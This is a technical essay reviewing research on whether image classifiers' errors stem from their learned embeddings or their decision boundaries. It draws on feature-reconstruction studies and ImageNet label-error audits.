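In *Perception Visualization*, Giulivi, Carman and Boracchi look for the same effect in a learned encoder. They adapted a pretrained ResNet-50 to PASCAL VOC, where one photograph can have several correct labels. They then used a decoder to invert the output of the network's last convolutional layer, a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position (100,352 in all). The decoder receives only this grid, without shortcuts from earlier layers that would have let it copy detail the last layer had lost.

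They trained the decoder on a weighted sum of three losses:

L = 0.2 L_MSE + 0.4 L_SSIM + 0.4 L_DSIM

The first is the squared pixel error between the photograph x and the rebuilt image y. The second is the negative of SSIM, so that a better structural match lowers the loss. The third sends the rebuilt image back through the encoder E and compares the features:

L_DSIM = ‖E(y) − E(x)‖²

Giulivi and colleagues added the third term because they feared that a decoder trained on pixels alone might learn to return the input photograph whether or not the prediction was correct. The original photograph would score perfectly on all three terms, so the loss doesn't reward a wrong object over the right one. But when the decoder can't recover the original, the third term favours a substitute with similar features in the classifier. For a misclassified photograph, that substitute may well look like the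 wrong class.

Giulivi and colleagues also assume that the features are consistent with the input when the prediction is correct and inconsistent with it when the prediction is wrong. Teterwak and colleagues would dispute this assumption, which rules out a flawed boundary as the cause of an error. If a misclassified ship were reconstructed as a perfect ship, Teterwak and colleagues would suspect the boundary, but someone who held this assumption would have to suspect the decoder.

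The reconstructions fit the assumption. When the network labelled a neon sign as a television, the reconstruction showed a rectangular object resembling a screen. Of the reconstructions from two other misclassified photographs, one showed a black and white object in water, suggesting a boat, and the other showed an orange shape suggesting a bus. In a fourth photograph, the network correctly reported a chair, but a heatmap showed that it had also relied on the region of a nearby table, and the decoder drew a second chair there.

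PASCAL VOC has no class for neon signs, and Giulivi and colleagues suggest the training set contains too few of them. They would collect more photographs of neon signs and retrain, which is a repair to the encoder. If the features already distinguished signs from screens, refitting the head might have been enough.

### The survey

To test whether other people could see the wrong objects, Giulivi and colleagues ran an online survey of graduate students taking courses related to machine learning. Each participant saw 30 photographs with explanations of the network's predictions, and had to say what the network had predicted for each one. The network had got 16 right and 14 wrong, but participants did not know which.

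One group saw the rebuilt images, and the other saw Grad-CAM heatmaps, which colour the regions of a photograph that contributed most to a class's score. Both groups chose between four classes and "I just can't tell". The four classes always included the network's answer. The other three were true labels of the photograph, with random classes added when there were too few true labels.

| Explanation shown | Participants | Correct guesses, 14 misclassified photographs | Correct guesses, 16 correctly classified photographs |
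| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 58 | 8.3% (± 1.3) | 95.9% (± 0.7) |
| Rebuilt image | 40 | 35.0% (± 3.0) | 75.5% (± 2.5) |

The figures in brackets are standard errors. Both differences between the groups are far too large to be chance.

Giulivi and colleagues infer that the decoder had not simply learned to copy the input image. If it had, the reconstruction of a misclassified photograph would have shown the true object, and participants could not have worked out the network's wrong answer from it.

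That inference is reasonable, but the jump from 8.3 to 35.0 per cent makes the effect look larger than it is. Random guessing among the four classes would give 25 per cent. The Grad-CAM group did much worse than that because they could see the true object in the photograph and mostly chose it. With the rebuilt images, people scored 10 points above guessing, or 4.9 photographs in 14 instead of 3.5.

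Some of those 10 points could come from elimination. A participant who saw a strange picture might have decided that the network had made a mistake, crossed out the true class and guessed among the other three. That guess would be right a third of the time, and more often for photographs with several true labels to cross out. But to reach 35 per cent this way, nearly everyone would have had to reject the true class nearly every time. It seems more likely that a few of the 14 pictures clearly showed the wrong object and many of the rest were unreadable. A breakdown of the results by photograph would settle which explanation is right.

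On correctly classified photographs, where the answer was visible in the photograph itself, people who had the rebuilt images chose it 20 points less often than people who had heatmaps. The blur in the rebuilt images evidently led some of them away from the right answer. A blurred image of a misclassified ship could have the same effect without containing anything doglike.

Several other features of the survey limit what it says about embeddings:

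- The website assigned people to the two groups in turn, so the groups should have been the same size. The 40 to 58 split means that more people gave up on the rebuilt images, perhaps because they were so hard to read. Those who stayed may have been better at reading them.
- Participants did not see the plain reconstruction. Giulivi and colleagues blended it with a Grad-CAM mask m for the predicted class, giving each pixel the value (1 − m) + m·y, so that regions with no influence on the prediction turned white. The mask depends on the head as well as the encoder. It can hide the part of the reconstruction that shows the true object and leave the part that resembles the wrong one.
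- For the misclassified group, they used only photographs for which the network had reported none of the true labels. These are complete misses, among which embedding errors are probably more common than among errors in general.

The mask can't explain the whole difference between the groups, because the Grad-CAM group had the same kind of location information but almost never guessed the wrong class. But a survey designed to test the embedding would show people the unmasked reconstruction without the photograph and ask them to name the object. Vondrick and colleagues came closer to that design.

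### A second decoder

A decoder trained on PASCAL VOC, which contains many televisions, trains and dogs, might produce images of them whenever the features are unclear. To check for this, Giulivi and colleagues trained a second decoder on 8,000 random ImageNet photographs, about as many as the 8,077 PASCAL VOC photographs they had used to train the classifier. They then compared the two decoders' reconstructions of four photographs.

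The wrong objects still appeared in the second decoder's reconstructions. The first picture still had features of a train, though they were less clear, and the third showed a television with both decoders. The second and fourth still contained parts of a dog, which may have been clearer than before in one of them. The wrong objects are therefore unlikely to have come from the first decoder's training photographs.

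The two decoders' agreement on four photographs doesn't show that the encoder is at fault, because the decoders have more in common than the encoder. For example, both learned from far fewer photographs than the 115,000 that Allakhverdov and colleagues used. A decoder with so little training may rely on coarse features such as "rectangle with a bright middle", which a television and a neon sign share, even if the 100,352 numbers also contain the details that distinguish them.

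### Digits redrawn as the wrong digit

The clearest reconstructions of the wrong object come from small networks that classify handwritten characters. The network in *Style Memory*, for example, reconstructed a misclassified 3 as something like a 5, and the same happened with handwritten letters. These reconstructions aren't evidence for a flawed embedding, because the decoder receives the predicted class as one of its inputs.

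The network computes the class probabilities p and 16 style numbers m from the same layer of 128 numbers, and the decoder g uses both:

x̂ = g(p, m)

Training rewards the network for both correct classes and accurate reconstructions, so the decoder learns to take the character's identity largely from p. When p wrongly favours 5, the decoder tends to draw a 5, whether the mistake arose in the embedding or at the decision boundary.

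In the two-number example, for instance, a decoder that received only the first cat's embedding would draw a cat. A decoder that also received the label "dog", and had learned to rely on it, would draw something more like a dog, even though there was nothing wrong with the embedding.

Correcting p made the misclassified digit look more like a 3, but that doesn't show whether p was wrong because the 128 numbers represented a 5 or because the last step classified them incorrectly. A decoder trained on the 128 numbers themselves could help determine which.

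Wiyatno and Orchard, who built the network, instead propose using the reconstructions to detect errors, since a poor match between input and reconstruction could indicate that a classification is wrong. This use benefits from the fact that the reconstruction shows the class the network predicted.

### Rebuilding the features that the true label requires

*Hierarchical Feature-level Reverse Propagation for Post-Training Neural Networks* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for inferring what a network's features should have been for it to give the right answer, rather than what picture the features describe. Ding, Wang and colleagues developed it to update trained networks, including ones that plan routes for self-driving cars.

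The calculation begins at the output. It changes the scores as little as possible until no class outscores the true one. It then works backwards through the later layers, whose weights stay frozen, and at each layer looks for the input that would produce the required output. If several inputs would do, it takes the one closest to the original features. For a linear layer with weights W and offsets b, at least as many inputs as outputs, and independent rows in W, the answer is

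h* = h + Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹(z* − b − Wh)

where h is the original embedding and z* the required scores. The difference between h* and h then serves as a diagnosis of how the earlier layers should change, and as a target for retraining them.

For the first cat, the original scores were 0.8 for cat and 0.9 for dog, and the smallest change that removes the dog's lead sets both to 0.85. With the dog offset frozen at 0.6, this requires an embedding of (0.85, 0.25). By this method, the encoder should have represented the ears as more pointed and the snout as shorter. But the error was in the decision boundary, and lowering the offset would have corrected it.

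The method would attribute any error to the embedding, because it always treats the later layers as correct. That is sensible for engineers who have decided to keep those layers, but it means the results can't be used as evidence for a flawed embedding.

Ding and colleagues took two photographs that a small network had misclassified and compared Grad-CAM heatmaps for the original and the required features. With the required features, the emphasis moved to a cat's right eye and whiskers in one photograph and to a dog's tail in the other. These are the regions that the frozen later layers would rely on for the true class. The heatmaps don't establish that the original features lacked information about the whiskers or the tail, since a different head might have been able to use those features unchanged.

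Ding and colleagues also measured the size of the required change relative to the original features at various points during training. The change was generally smaller near the output in networks with higher test accuracy, but this relationship weakened and sometimes reversed towards the earliest layers. They note that approximation errors build up as the calculation moves backwards, so a large required change in an early layer may be a poor measure of how wrong that layer was.

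In 63 of 85 comparisons on image classification, the best version of retraining with the required features as targets was significantly more accurate than ordinary retraining, and in 4 it was significantly less accurate. Most of the gains were small, such as a rise from 94.87 to 95.07 per cent in average accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. But in each comparison, both methods retrained the same layers and froze the rest. The gains therefore show that the targets are useful for training, but not which part of the network the errors started in.

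## Errors that lie in the label or in an ambiguous image

Blaming either the boundary or the embedding assumes that the classifier's answer was wrong. On ImageNet, an answer counts as wrong when it differs from the one label recorded for the photograph, and sometimes that label is at fault. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) describes how ImageNet's creators searched the internet for pictures of a class, then asked annotators whether that class was present. Annotators did not compare that class with the other 999 or list what else was in the picture.

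Some of the labels are wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) show a photograph labelled "pier" in which they found a suspension bridge and a cliff but no pier. Another, labelled "Saharan horned viper", shows a sidewinder, a snake that non-experts can barely tell apart from the viper. They traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. For this image, the answer "sidewinder" is correct but counts as an error.

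Other labels are correct but incomplete. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a photograph that contains an ox, a barn and a fence but is labeled only "ox". The answer "barn" would count as an error.

Some classes also overlap. ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses" and for "laptop" and "notebook", and its class "tusker", an animal with tusks, includes every African elephant. The title of *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) comes from a photograph of an unbaked bagel labeled "dough", and people could reasonably defend either answer. A photograph that is merely difficult has one right answer. A kuvasz, a large white dog, is not a Great Pyrenees even if most people would confuse them, so a classifier that mixes up the two breeds may have a flawed embedding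 or boundary.

### A mouse on a desk

Suppose a photograph shows a computer mouse on a desk, in front of a keyboard, a monitor and a desktop computer. The image is labeled "mouse", but the classifier predicts "desktop computer".

Neither the boundary nor the embedding is at fault here. A good decoder would draw what the photograph shows, a desk with computer equipment on it, so the argument from faithful reconstructions implies that the embedding is sound and the boundary is flawed. But moving the boundary until this photograph was classified as "mouse", its recorded label, would also change the answer for similar desks labelled "desktop computer". The photograph's embedding may well lie among those of photographs labelled "desktop computer", which would fit the definition of an embedding error if the recorded label were the only right answer. But those photographs show the same objects,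 so their embeddings should be similar.

Beyer and colleagues measured how arbitrary the recorded label is in such scenes. More than three quarters of the photographs that contain a desktop computer also contain a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. The researchers calculated that a classifier choosing at random among the valid labels would match the recorded label 29.9 per cent of the time, on average, for the "desktop computer" class. Two of the best classifiers then available matched it 71.1 per cent of the time, and VGG-16, a much older network, matched it 60.0 per cent of the time. All three had apparently learned cues to which object the collectors had searched for. A classifier can therefore be marked wrong on these photographs for naming an object that is present but was not the search term.

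Whether "desktop computer" is a valid answer depends on what is in the image. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed a photograph of a desk with a mouse and a monitor that their classifier had called "desktop computer". They counted this as a real mistake, probably caused by the surroundings, because the photograph showed no desktop computer. Volkov and colleagues list eight labels for a photograph recorded as "computer mouse", including "desk", "space bar" and "window shade", but not "desktop computer". In cases like these, a reconstruction as small as those of Teterwak and colleagues could look faithful without showing whether there was a computer under the desk.

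### How many labels are faulty

Four reviews give an idea of how common these cases are. They differ in what they count, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Review | What it covered | Who judged | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beyer and colleagues, 2020 | 24,889 validation photographs on which at least one of six classifiers disagreed with the recorded label | Five crowd workers per task | About 29% contain several objects or fit duplicate classes |
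| Vasudevan and colleagues, 2022 | 676 apparent mistakes by one classifier | A panel of five researchers | 298 (44%) were correct, unclear or badly labelled |
| Peychev and colleagues, 2024 | Apparent errors of 962 classifiers | A program that used earlier human labels | Missing labels explain up to 60% of a classifier's errors |
| Volkov and colleagues, 2026 | All 50,000 validation photographs | Seven trained annotators, who could see suggestions from models | About 12% have a wrong label and 33.3% have several valid ones |

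The 2026 figures are the most complete. Volkov and colleagues counted 1,886 photographs that contain nothing from any of the 1,000 classes and 4,150 that have a wrong label although a right one exists. Together, these two groups make up the 12 per cent. In 28,685 photographs, or 57 per cent, the recorded label is the only valid one.

Earlier estimates were lower. Peychev and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Northcutt and colleagues that found just over 5.8 per cent of labels to be wrong, but people in that study checked only the labels that an algorithm had flagged. According to the labels that Beyer and colleagues collected, 14.9 per cent of photographs have several valid labels. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) put that figure at 21.6 per cent. Its annotators chose every label that applied to each of 10,000 photographs, ten from each class.

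Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to having first told annotators to label every visible object. They dropped this instruction after finding that annotators were marking objects a few dozen pixels wide, which could be recognised only from context. The figure of 33.3 per cent is therefore probably too high for objects that a viewer would notice at once. The annotators were still checking their work when the paper was published, though the researchers expected only minor changes.

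### How many errors fall on them

Vasudevan and colleagues examined ViT-3B, a transformer with three billion weights whose answers match 89.5 per cent of ImageNet's recorded labels. They tested it on 20,000 validation photographs for which earlier reviewers had approved alternative labels. Its 676 apparent mistakes were the answers that matched none of the approved labels.

No earlier classifier had given the same answer for 221 of them, so nobody had judged those answers. All five panel members examined these, discussed any disagreements and voted. They decided that in 140 cases the answer was correct or the recorded label was wrong. One such answer was "taxi", for a yellow car with no obvious taxi markings. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis and found the same model with the same style of number plate.

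After a second look at the other answers, 378 mistakes remained. If the classifier disagreed with the single recorded labels as often on these 20,000 photographs as on the whole validation set, it made about 2,100 apparent errors on them, and the panel upheld only about 18 per cent of those. This rough estimate suggests that most of a very accurate classifier's apparent errors are not clear errors.

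The panel rated 40.7 per cent of the 378 remaining mistakes as major, meaning that a person who understood the classes would find the answer obviously wrong. In one, the classifier mistook pieces of dough for a jigsaw puzzle. Another 14.3 per cent involved an object with no ImageNet class of its own, such as a chinchilla that the classifier called a hamster.

Peychev and colleagues wrote a program to sort errors without a panel. It first accepts any answer that duplicates or includes the recorded class, then any answer that earlier reviewers approved for that photograph. The share of errors explained by missing labels rises with a classifier's accuracy and is larger for manufactured objects than for living things. The program extends Vasudevan and colleagues' findings to many more classifiers, but it relies partly on their labels, so it doesn't independently check whether the panel was right.

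The classifiers used in the reconstruction work are older and make more mistakes of their own. Beyer and colleagues tested two of the same designs, the standard ResNet-152 and Inception-V3:

| Classifier | Error rate, recorded labels | Error rate, reassessed labels | Relative fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-152 | 21.8% | 15.2% | 30% |
| Inception-V3 | 22.8% | 16.4% | 28% |

The reassessed rate excludes 3,163 photographs for which the crowd workers' answers supported no label. It is also a net figure, because the new labels can remove some errors and add others.

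These changes can almost cancel out, as they did for EVA-02, a much stronger classifier that Volkov and colleagues tested. Leaving out photographs with no valid class, its accuracy was 91.33 per cent on the old labels and 91.38 per cent on the new ones. Among the 4,150 photographs with a wrong label and a valid alternative, EVA-02 had predicted a valid class for about 1,400, which made up a third of its 4,171 apparent errors. Since its accuracy hardly changed, roughly 1,400 or more answers that had counted as correct must now count as wrong, presumably because EVA-02 often predicted the faulty label.

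Errors in the old labels also complicate any comparison of reconstruction fidelity between correctly classified and misclassified photographs, because each group contains photographs that belong in the other.

### One photograph with two labels

Vasudevan and colleagues also found that 797 of ImageNet's validation photographs, about 1.6 per cent, are exact copies of training photographs but have different labels. Many show animals that are hard to tell apart, such as similar dog breeds, and others show several objects.

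Identical photographs have identical embeddings, so no change to the encoder or the head can make a classifier match two conflicting labels. A classifier that has learned the training label will give the same answer for the validation copy, and that answer will be counted as wrong. ResNet-50 matched the recorded labels of these validation photographs only 26.9 per cent of the time, but scored 80.1 per cent when the researchers accepted every approved label. Retraining without the copies raised its agreement with the recorded labels to 40.2 per cent, so the conflicting labels had caused some of the errors.

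Wrong training labels can, however, cause real embedding errors, because the encoder learns from them. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained networks on photographs with some wrong labels until the networks reproduced nearly all of the wrong labels. The true class was the closest class in the embedding space, apart from the labelled one, for at most 8 per cent of the mislabelled photographs, so training had moved their embeddings away from their true classes.

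That result concerns the mislabelled training photographs themselves, and their effect on how other photographs are classified may be modest. Beyer and colleagues removed the roughly 10 per cent of ImageNet's training photographs whose labels conflicted with a strong classifier's predictions, and ResNet-152's accuracy on the original validation labels rose only from 78.0 to 78.6 per cent.

### Ambiguous images in reconstructions

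In *Pushing the Limits of Capsule Networks*, Nair, Doshi and Keselj (2017) used reconstructions to look for ambiguity. Their network represents each class with its own vector of 16 numbers and predicts the class with the longest vector. The decoder normally receives only the predicted class's vector. Nair and colleagues gave it each of the other classes' vectors in turn, to see what the network had encoded for the classes it didn't predict.

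When the network was confident and correct, reconstructions from the losing classes were unrecognisable. But for most errors, the reconstruction from the true class was a meaningful picture. One handwritten digit looked like something between a 3 and a 5, and one item of clothing could have been either a "shirt" or a "T-shirt/top". The researchers found that the misclassified images were ambiguous to people as well.

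In this small student project, the researchers judged the pictures themselves and later noted that their software deviated from the published network design. Choosing which class's numbers to pass on also gives the decoder information about which class to draw, much as in *Style Memory*. The idea is still useful because an ambiguous image should yield plausible pictures of both classes, which a single reconstruction can't show.

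### Which photographs to remove before counting

Teterwak and colleagues gave no rule for choosing their misclassified examples, so only a check against newer labels could show how many are like the desk photograph. A faithful reconstruction of such a photograph is not evidence of a flawed boundary, because a sound embedding and a sound boundary would produce the same reconstruction.

Suppose 80 of 100 apparent errors are reconstructed faithfully, and 30 are not errors at all, in line with the fall for ResNet-152. If all 30 were reconstructed faithfully, removing them leaves 50 faithful reconstructions out of 70, or 71 per cent. A correction of this size weakens the case for a flawed boundary but doesn't overturn it. The correction is probably smaller for the robust ResNet-152, which supplied the main set of examples, because robust training usually lowers accuracy and a less accurate classifier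 makes more real errors.

The survey in *Perception Visualization* is less exposed to this problem because its misclassified photographs were all complete misses, in which the model named none of the labelled objects. Wrong or missing labels could still have put a photograph in that group.

A repeat of Teterwak and colleagues' comparison could start from the 28,685 photographs whose recorded label is the only valid one. EVA-02 misclassified about 890 of these, roughly a fifth of its apparent errors. Those images are enough to compute a fidelity score, though they would still include real confusions between similar breeds, which are hard to see in such small pictures.

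## Which layer is rebuilt, and where the learned boundary lies

The studies that disagree about misclassified images rebuilt them from different representations. Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2012), in *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection*, the preprint of *HOGgles*, used edge features that were not learned. *Perception Visualization* used a learned layer shortly before the head. Teterwak and colleagues used the logits, which the head produces.

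| | Vondrick and colleagues | *Perception Visualization* | Teterwak and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Features inverted | HOG, before any learned weights | Last convolutional layer, a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 numbers per position | 1,000 logits, after the head |
| Classifier | Deformable parts model, an object detector | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152, robust and standard |
| Dataset | PASCAL VOC 2007, 20 classes | PASCAL VOC, 20 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
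| Decoder | Paired dictionaries | Convolutional network | BigGAN generator, 64 by 64 pixels |
| Decoder's loss | Squared error in pixels and in features | Squared pixel error, SSIM and distance between features | Adversarial loss only |
| Choice of misclassified images | Highest-scoring false alarms | Photographs for which the network reported none of the true labels | No stated rule |
| What the pictures showed | The wrong object | The wrong object | The original scene |
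| Conclusion | The features are at fault | The features do not match the photograph | The decision boundaries are at fault |

In the detector, the learned templates multiply the HOG features directly, so the rebuilt picture shows the head's input. The ResNet-50 averages its grid over the 49 positions before the head, so the decoder in that study received 49 times as many numbers as the head, including information about position that the averaging removes. None of the three studies inverted a deep classifier's embedding, defined here as the vector that enters the final layer. Neukirch and colleagues did, but they regarded the pictures as unreliable.

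### The objection to using logits

The boundary between classes i and j is the surface (wᵢ − wⱼ)·h + bᵢ − bⱼ = 0, and everything that training can adjust about it is in W and b. Once the head has computed z = Wh + b, both have acted. The only step left is to take the largest score, and among logits the boundary between the two classes is simply

zᵢ = zⱼ

This is the same for every classifier with these classes, however it was trained, so training can't have put it in the wrong place.

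The conclusion of Teterwak and colleagues is therefore awkward in their own terms. They call the logits the embedding, so the learned boundary is part of the embedding. Blaming the boundary instead of the embedding would then mean blaming the rule of taking the largest score. They presumably mean the head, but they reconstructed the images from the head's output.

A classifier can mislabel an image because of a small difference between two logits. Suppose a photograph of a beagle receives logits of 9.1 for beagle, 9.3 for foxhound, 1.4 for teapot and −2.0 for bus. The classifier labels it "foxhound" because of a gap of 0.2. That gap makes foxhound e^0.2 ≈ 1.22 times as probable as beagle, so the probabilities are about 55 per cent for foxhound and 45 per cent for beagle, with almost nothing left for teapot and bus.

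The decoder receives all four scores, and the combination fits a hound. Swapping the two dog scores would correct the label, but it would move the vector by only 0.2 × √2 ≈ 0.28 units, about 2 per cent of its 13.2-unit length. The robust decoder's pictures stayed recognisable under noise with a standard deviation of 0.74 on every logit, so we shouldn't expect it to produce a visibly different dog after a change this small. It would produce much the same hound whether the head had set the foxhound offset slightly too high or the encoder had represented the ears as slightly too much like a foxhound's.

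A test by Teterwak and colleagues fits this example. They rebuilt 500 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes using the robust ResNet-152's logits, then classified the rebuilt images. The new label matched the network's original prediction 54 per cent of the time when that prediction was correct and 35 per cent when it was wrong. For the standard ResNet-152, the figures were 49.3 and 29.9 per cent. A rebuilt image can therefore look faithful to a person and still lose whatever decided the label. Wrong predictions may have been preserved less often because the top class led by a narrower margin, which is easier to lose.

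The reconstruction can also change when the decision doesn't. Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the order of the classes or their probabilities. When Teterwak and colleagues did this with the robust network, the reconstructions changed in contrast and sharpness, and in one hockey scene three players seemed to merge into one.

### The reply, and what it secures

The objection has a good answer. The head computes the logits from the embedding and nothing else, so whatever a decoder can recover about the photograph from the logits was already present in the embedding. If G is a decoder for logits, then

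x̂ = G(z) = G(Wh + b)

and the right-hand side is itself a decoder for h. The head can lose information but can't add any about the photograph. In ResNet-152 it reduces 2,048 numbers to 1,000, so at least 1,048 independent directions disappear. A faithful picture from logits is therefore a stronger result than an equally faithful picture from the embedding would be. An unfaithful one is harder to interpret, because the head may have discarded what was missing.

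The decoder can also learn to undo much of what the head does. In the two-number example, every dog score includes the same offset of 0.6, so a decoder trained on that classifier's scores would learn to correct for it. It would draw the first cat as a cat, even though "dog" had the higher score. So logits can reveal this kind of boundary error, despite coming after the boundary.

What the reply secures is the presence of information. It doesn't establish that the embedding arranges images by class in a way that a reasonable rule could use. Suppose one entry of an embedding took the values 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for three cats and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for three dogs. A flexible decoder could learn which values belong to cats and draw every animal correctly, but no single threshold on that entry would separate them. A linear head would make mistakes on it however well we fitted the weights. (An invertible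 network is the limiting case, since it keeps every detail of the images it gets wrong.)

A decoder with millions of weights uses the same numbers very differently from a linear head. The faithful reconstructions are evidence against an embedding error in which the encoder has lost the object altogether, but they are much weaker evidence against one in which it has kept the object and placed it among images of another class.

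### How much the losing classes contribute

If decoders relied mainly on the highest scores, even a wrong answer should strongly affect the reconstruction. Dosovitskiy and Brox tested this on AlexNet with a photograph of a red apple, which they also recoloured green and blue. The network classified the red apple as a pomegranate with 93 per cent confidence, the green one as a Granny Smith with 99 per cent and the blue one as a croquet ball with 96 per cent.

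They then used the same decoder to rebuild each image from three versions of its class scores. One version kept all 1,000 scores, another kept only the five largest and set the rest to zero, and the third set only the five largest to zero. Picture quality depended much more on the other 995 scores than on the top five. The decoder also recovered the apple's colour precisely. Dosovitskiy and Brox connect this with "dark knowledge", the idea that the small probabilities of the losing classes carry more information than the prediction itself.

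The comparison is somewhat uneven, because one version removes 995 scores and the other removes five. The decoder had also trained only on complete sets of scores, so its poor pictures from five scores may partly reflect unfamiliar input. Separate decoders trained on each subset would measure more fairly what each contains. But neither problem explains why the decoder could still rebuild the picture without the top five scores.

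For a misclassified photograph, the top five scores always include the mistaken class and often include the true one. If the decoder hardly needs those five scores, it hardly needs the ones that determine which of the two classes ranks higher. The blue apple raises a further difficulty, because a round blue object would be both a faithful reconstruction and a reasonable picture of a croquet ball.

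### The scene in single channels

In a 2026 preprint, Shu offers a possible explanation for why so much of the scene survives, based on the features just before the head. Shu examines one channel of the last convolutional stage at a time, sending only that channel's activations backwards through the network. With no corrections, the result is the gradient of ½‖hᵢ‖² with respect to the pixels, where hᵢ is the channel's whole grid of activations. This gradient gives the direction of pixel change that increases ½‖hᵢ‖² fastest.

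Uncorrected gradients of this kind make poor pictures. Shu therefore adds a small corrector at each stage, which normalises each plane of the signal and then applies a learned scale and offset. Training adjusts these few numbers until a weighted sum of the channel pictures resembles the photograph.

In four convolutional networks, single channels produced pictures of the whole scene, including the background. The pictures differed in colour, texture and emphasis. Shu measured how much of their energy (summed squared pixel values) came from one shared pattern per photograph. The average share was 77.4 per cent for ConvNeXt-Base on bird photographs and 95.9 per cent for ResNet-50 on pet photographs.

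Let Vᵢ be the picture for channel i. It can be written as CᵢB + δᵢ, where B is the shared scene, Cᵢ is its strength in that channel and δᵢ is whatever is peculiar to the channel. Combining the pictures with the head's weights for one class gives

Σ wᵢVᵢ = B Σ wᵢCᵢ + Σ wᵢδᵢ

Some weights are positive and others negative, so the scene can largely cancel out. If two channels each contain the scene at strength 10 and one also contains a beak at strength 2, weights of 1 and −1 remove the scene and leave the beak.

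In the bird photographs, 42.5 per cent of the energy in the channels with positive weights fell on the bird, and the share was the same for the channels with negative weights. The animals in Shu's two datasets cover roughly 40 to 55 per cent of the image, so neither group alone concentrated on the bird. In the full sum, 72.2 per cent of the energy fell on the bird.

These measurements use the correct class, so applying them to misclassified photographs is an inference. If the shared scene dominates the features and the class depends on small differences between channels, a decoder that uses the features before the head should reconstruct the right scene for most photographs, including those the classifier gets wrong. An encoder error confined to those small differences would leave the picture almost intact, and so would an error in the head's weights. A faithful picture would therefore be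 normal whether the flaw was in the embedding or the decision boundary.

The same reasoning might explain why reconstructions from logits still have recognisable backgrounds. The cancellation is incomplete, and each of the 1,000 classes leaves a different remainder, which a decoder can combine with the others.

This inference is tentative, though. One channel of a 7 by 7 grid has only 49 numbers, which can't specify a detailed scene. Much of the detail in its picture must come from earlier layers, which the backward pass also uses. Shu found that energy was spread almost as widely across the image with untrained correctors (0.869, where 1 is perfectly even) as with trained ones (0.894), although the pictures from untrained correctors barely resembled the photograph. The breadth of the pictures is therefore partly a product of the method. The concentration on the foreground also did not appear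 in a vision transformer, ViT-B/16.

One experiment connects the channel pictures to the network's classifications. Shu ranked channels by how much of their energy fell on the tail of one Birman cat, then removed 70 per cent of them and tested other photographs of Birmans. The probability the network gave to "Birman" was 0.61 after removing the channels that emphasised the tail most, 0.88 after removing those that emphasised it least and 0.83 after removing channels at random. So the differences between channels matter to the classification, at least for this breed.

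### Which differences could explain the disagreement

The most visible difference between the two studies of deep networks is the layer they reconstruct from. *Perception Visualization* uses the grid before the head, which contains at least as much information as the logits of the same network. Dosovitskiy and Brox found that reconstruction error in AlexNet roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the layer after it. The choice of layer alone should therefore give *Perception Visualization* the more faithful pictures, but its pictures are less faithful, so something else must outweigh the advantage of the earlier layer.

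The decoder is a better candidate. On HOG features, the dictionaries of Vondrick and colleagues had a normalised error of 0.61, while the network of Dosovitskiy and Brox had 0.24. The comparison favours the network because it was trained to minimise this error, but the gap is large. The network also recovered the overall brightness of images, which HOG normalises away. Dosovitskiy and Brox suggest that it may recognise noise by edges that run equally in all directions. If so, it might treat faint ripples as noise and produce water where the dictionaries produced a car. Running it on that patch would test how much of the car came from the features.

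On the other hand, the pictures rebuilt from HOG do seem related to what a detector can use. Across the 20 PASCAL VOC categories, Vondrick and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.77 between how often people could name the rebuilt objects and how well a leading detector performed. The correlation might disappear with a decoder that recovered more detail, because such a decoder could use information that a linear template can't.

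The decoders in *Perception Visualization* also learned from far less data, about 8,000 photographs, whereas Teterwak and colleagues used ImageNet's training set of about 1.3 million. Giulivi and colleagues tried an adversarial loss, which might have sharpened their pictures, but dropped it because it didn't help with such a large, sparse set of features.

A decoder could also reconstruct the input too well. Giulivi and colleagues warn that a decoder trained only on image losses may return the input whether or not the prediction is right. If so, a faithful reconstruction would reveal little about how the classifier went wrong.

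The warning doesn't apply directly to the work of Teterwak and colleagues, because their adversarial loss is closer to the feature-matching term that Giulivi and colleagues added as a safeguard than to an image loss. A decoder also can't copy a new photograph that it never receives. If it reliably reconstructs the right object for photographs outside its training set, their embeddings must contain enough information to identify it.

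But the warning is right that the losses reward different things. An image loss rewards the decoder for using any trace of the original object, even one that the head doesn't use. A feature-matching loss can be low even if the decoder draws a different object, as long as the encoder gives that object similar features. Two decoders trained with different losses could therefore draw different objects from the same embedding, and each could still have a low loss. The weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 in *Perception Visualization* don't show which tendency is stronger there, because the three losses are in different units.

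The choice of errors probably matters as much as the decoder. The other two studies selected clear mistakes, while Teterwak and colleagues may have included many near ties like the beagle. The datasets add to this difference because most of PASCAL VOC's 20 classes look different from one another. If an encoder confuses a bus with a chair, the reconstruction should look visibly wrong, but it may not if the encoder confuses two similar ImageNet breeds.

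Robust training could have contributed to the faithful reconstructions, but it can't fully explain them, since the standard ResNet-152 also reconstructed misclassified photographs faithfully.

All these differences occur together, so the published pictures can't show how much each one matters. A cleaner comparison would use one network and one set of confident errors between classes that look different. Separate decoders of the same type, trained with the same loss and photographs, would rebuild images from the grid, the embedding and the logits. If the true object appeared in pictures from the embedding but not in those from the logits, it was probably lost in the head. If the wrong object already appeared in pictures from the grid, the layers before the head would be the more likely source of the error.

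## What a faithful reconstruction proves about an embedding

If an encoder copies the photograph, so that h = x, its decoder can return its input unchanged, and every reconstruction is perfect, including those of photographs that the head gets wrong. But a linear head on raw pixels would classify photographs very poorly, because it gives each pixel a fixed weight, while a dog can be any colour and appear anywhere in the frame. No choice of weights would solve this, so most of the errors would be embedding errors. The argument from faithful reconstructions wrongly implies that this encoder has no flaws and that every error comes from the boundary.

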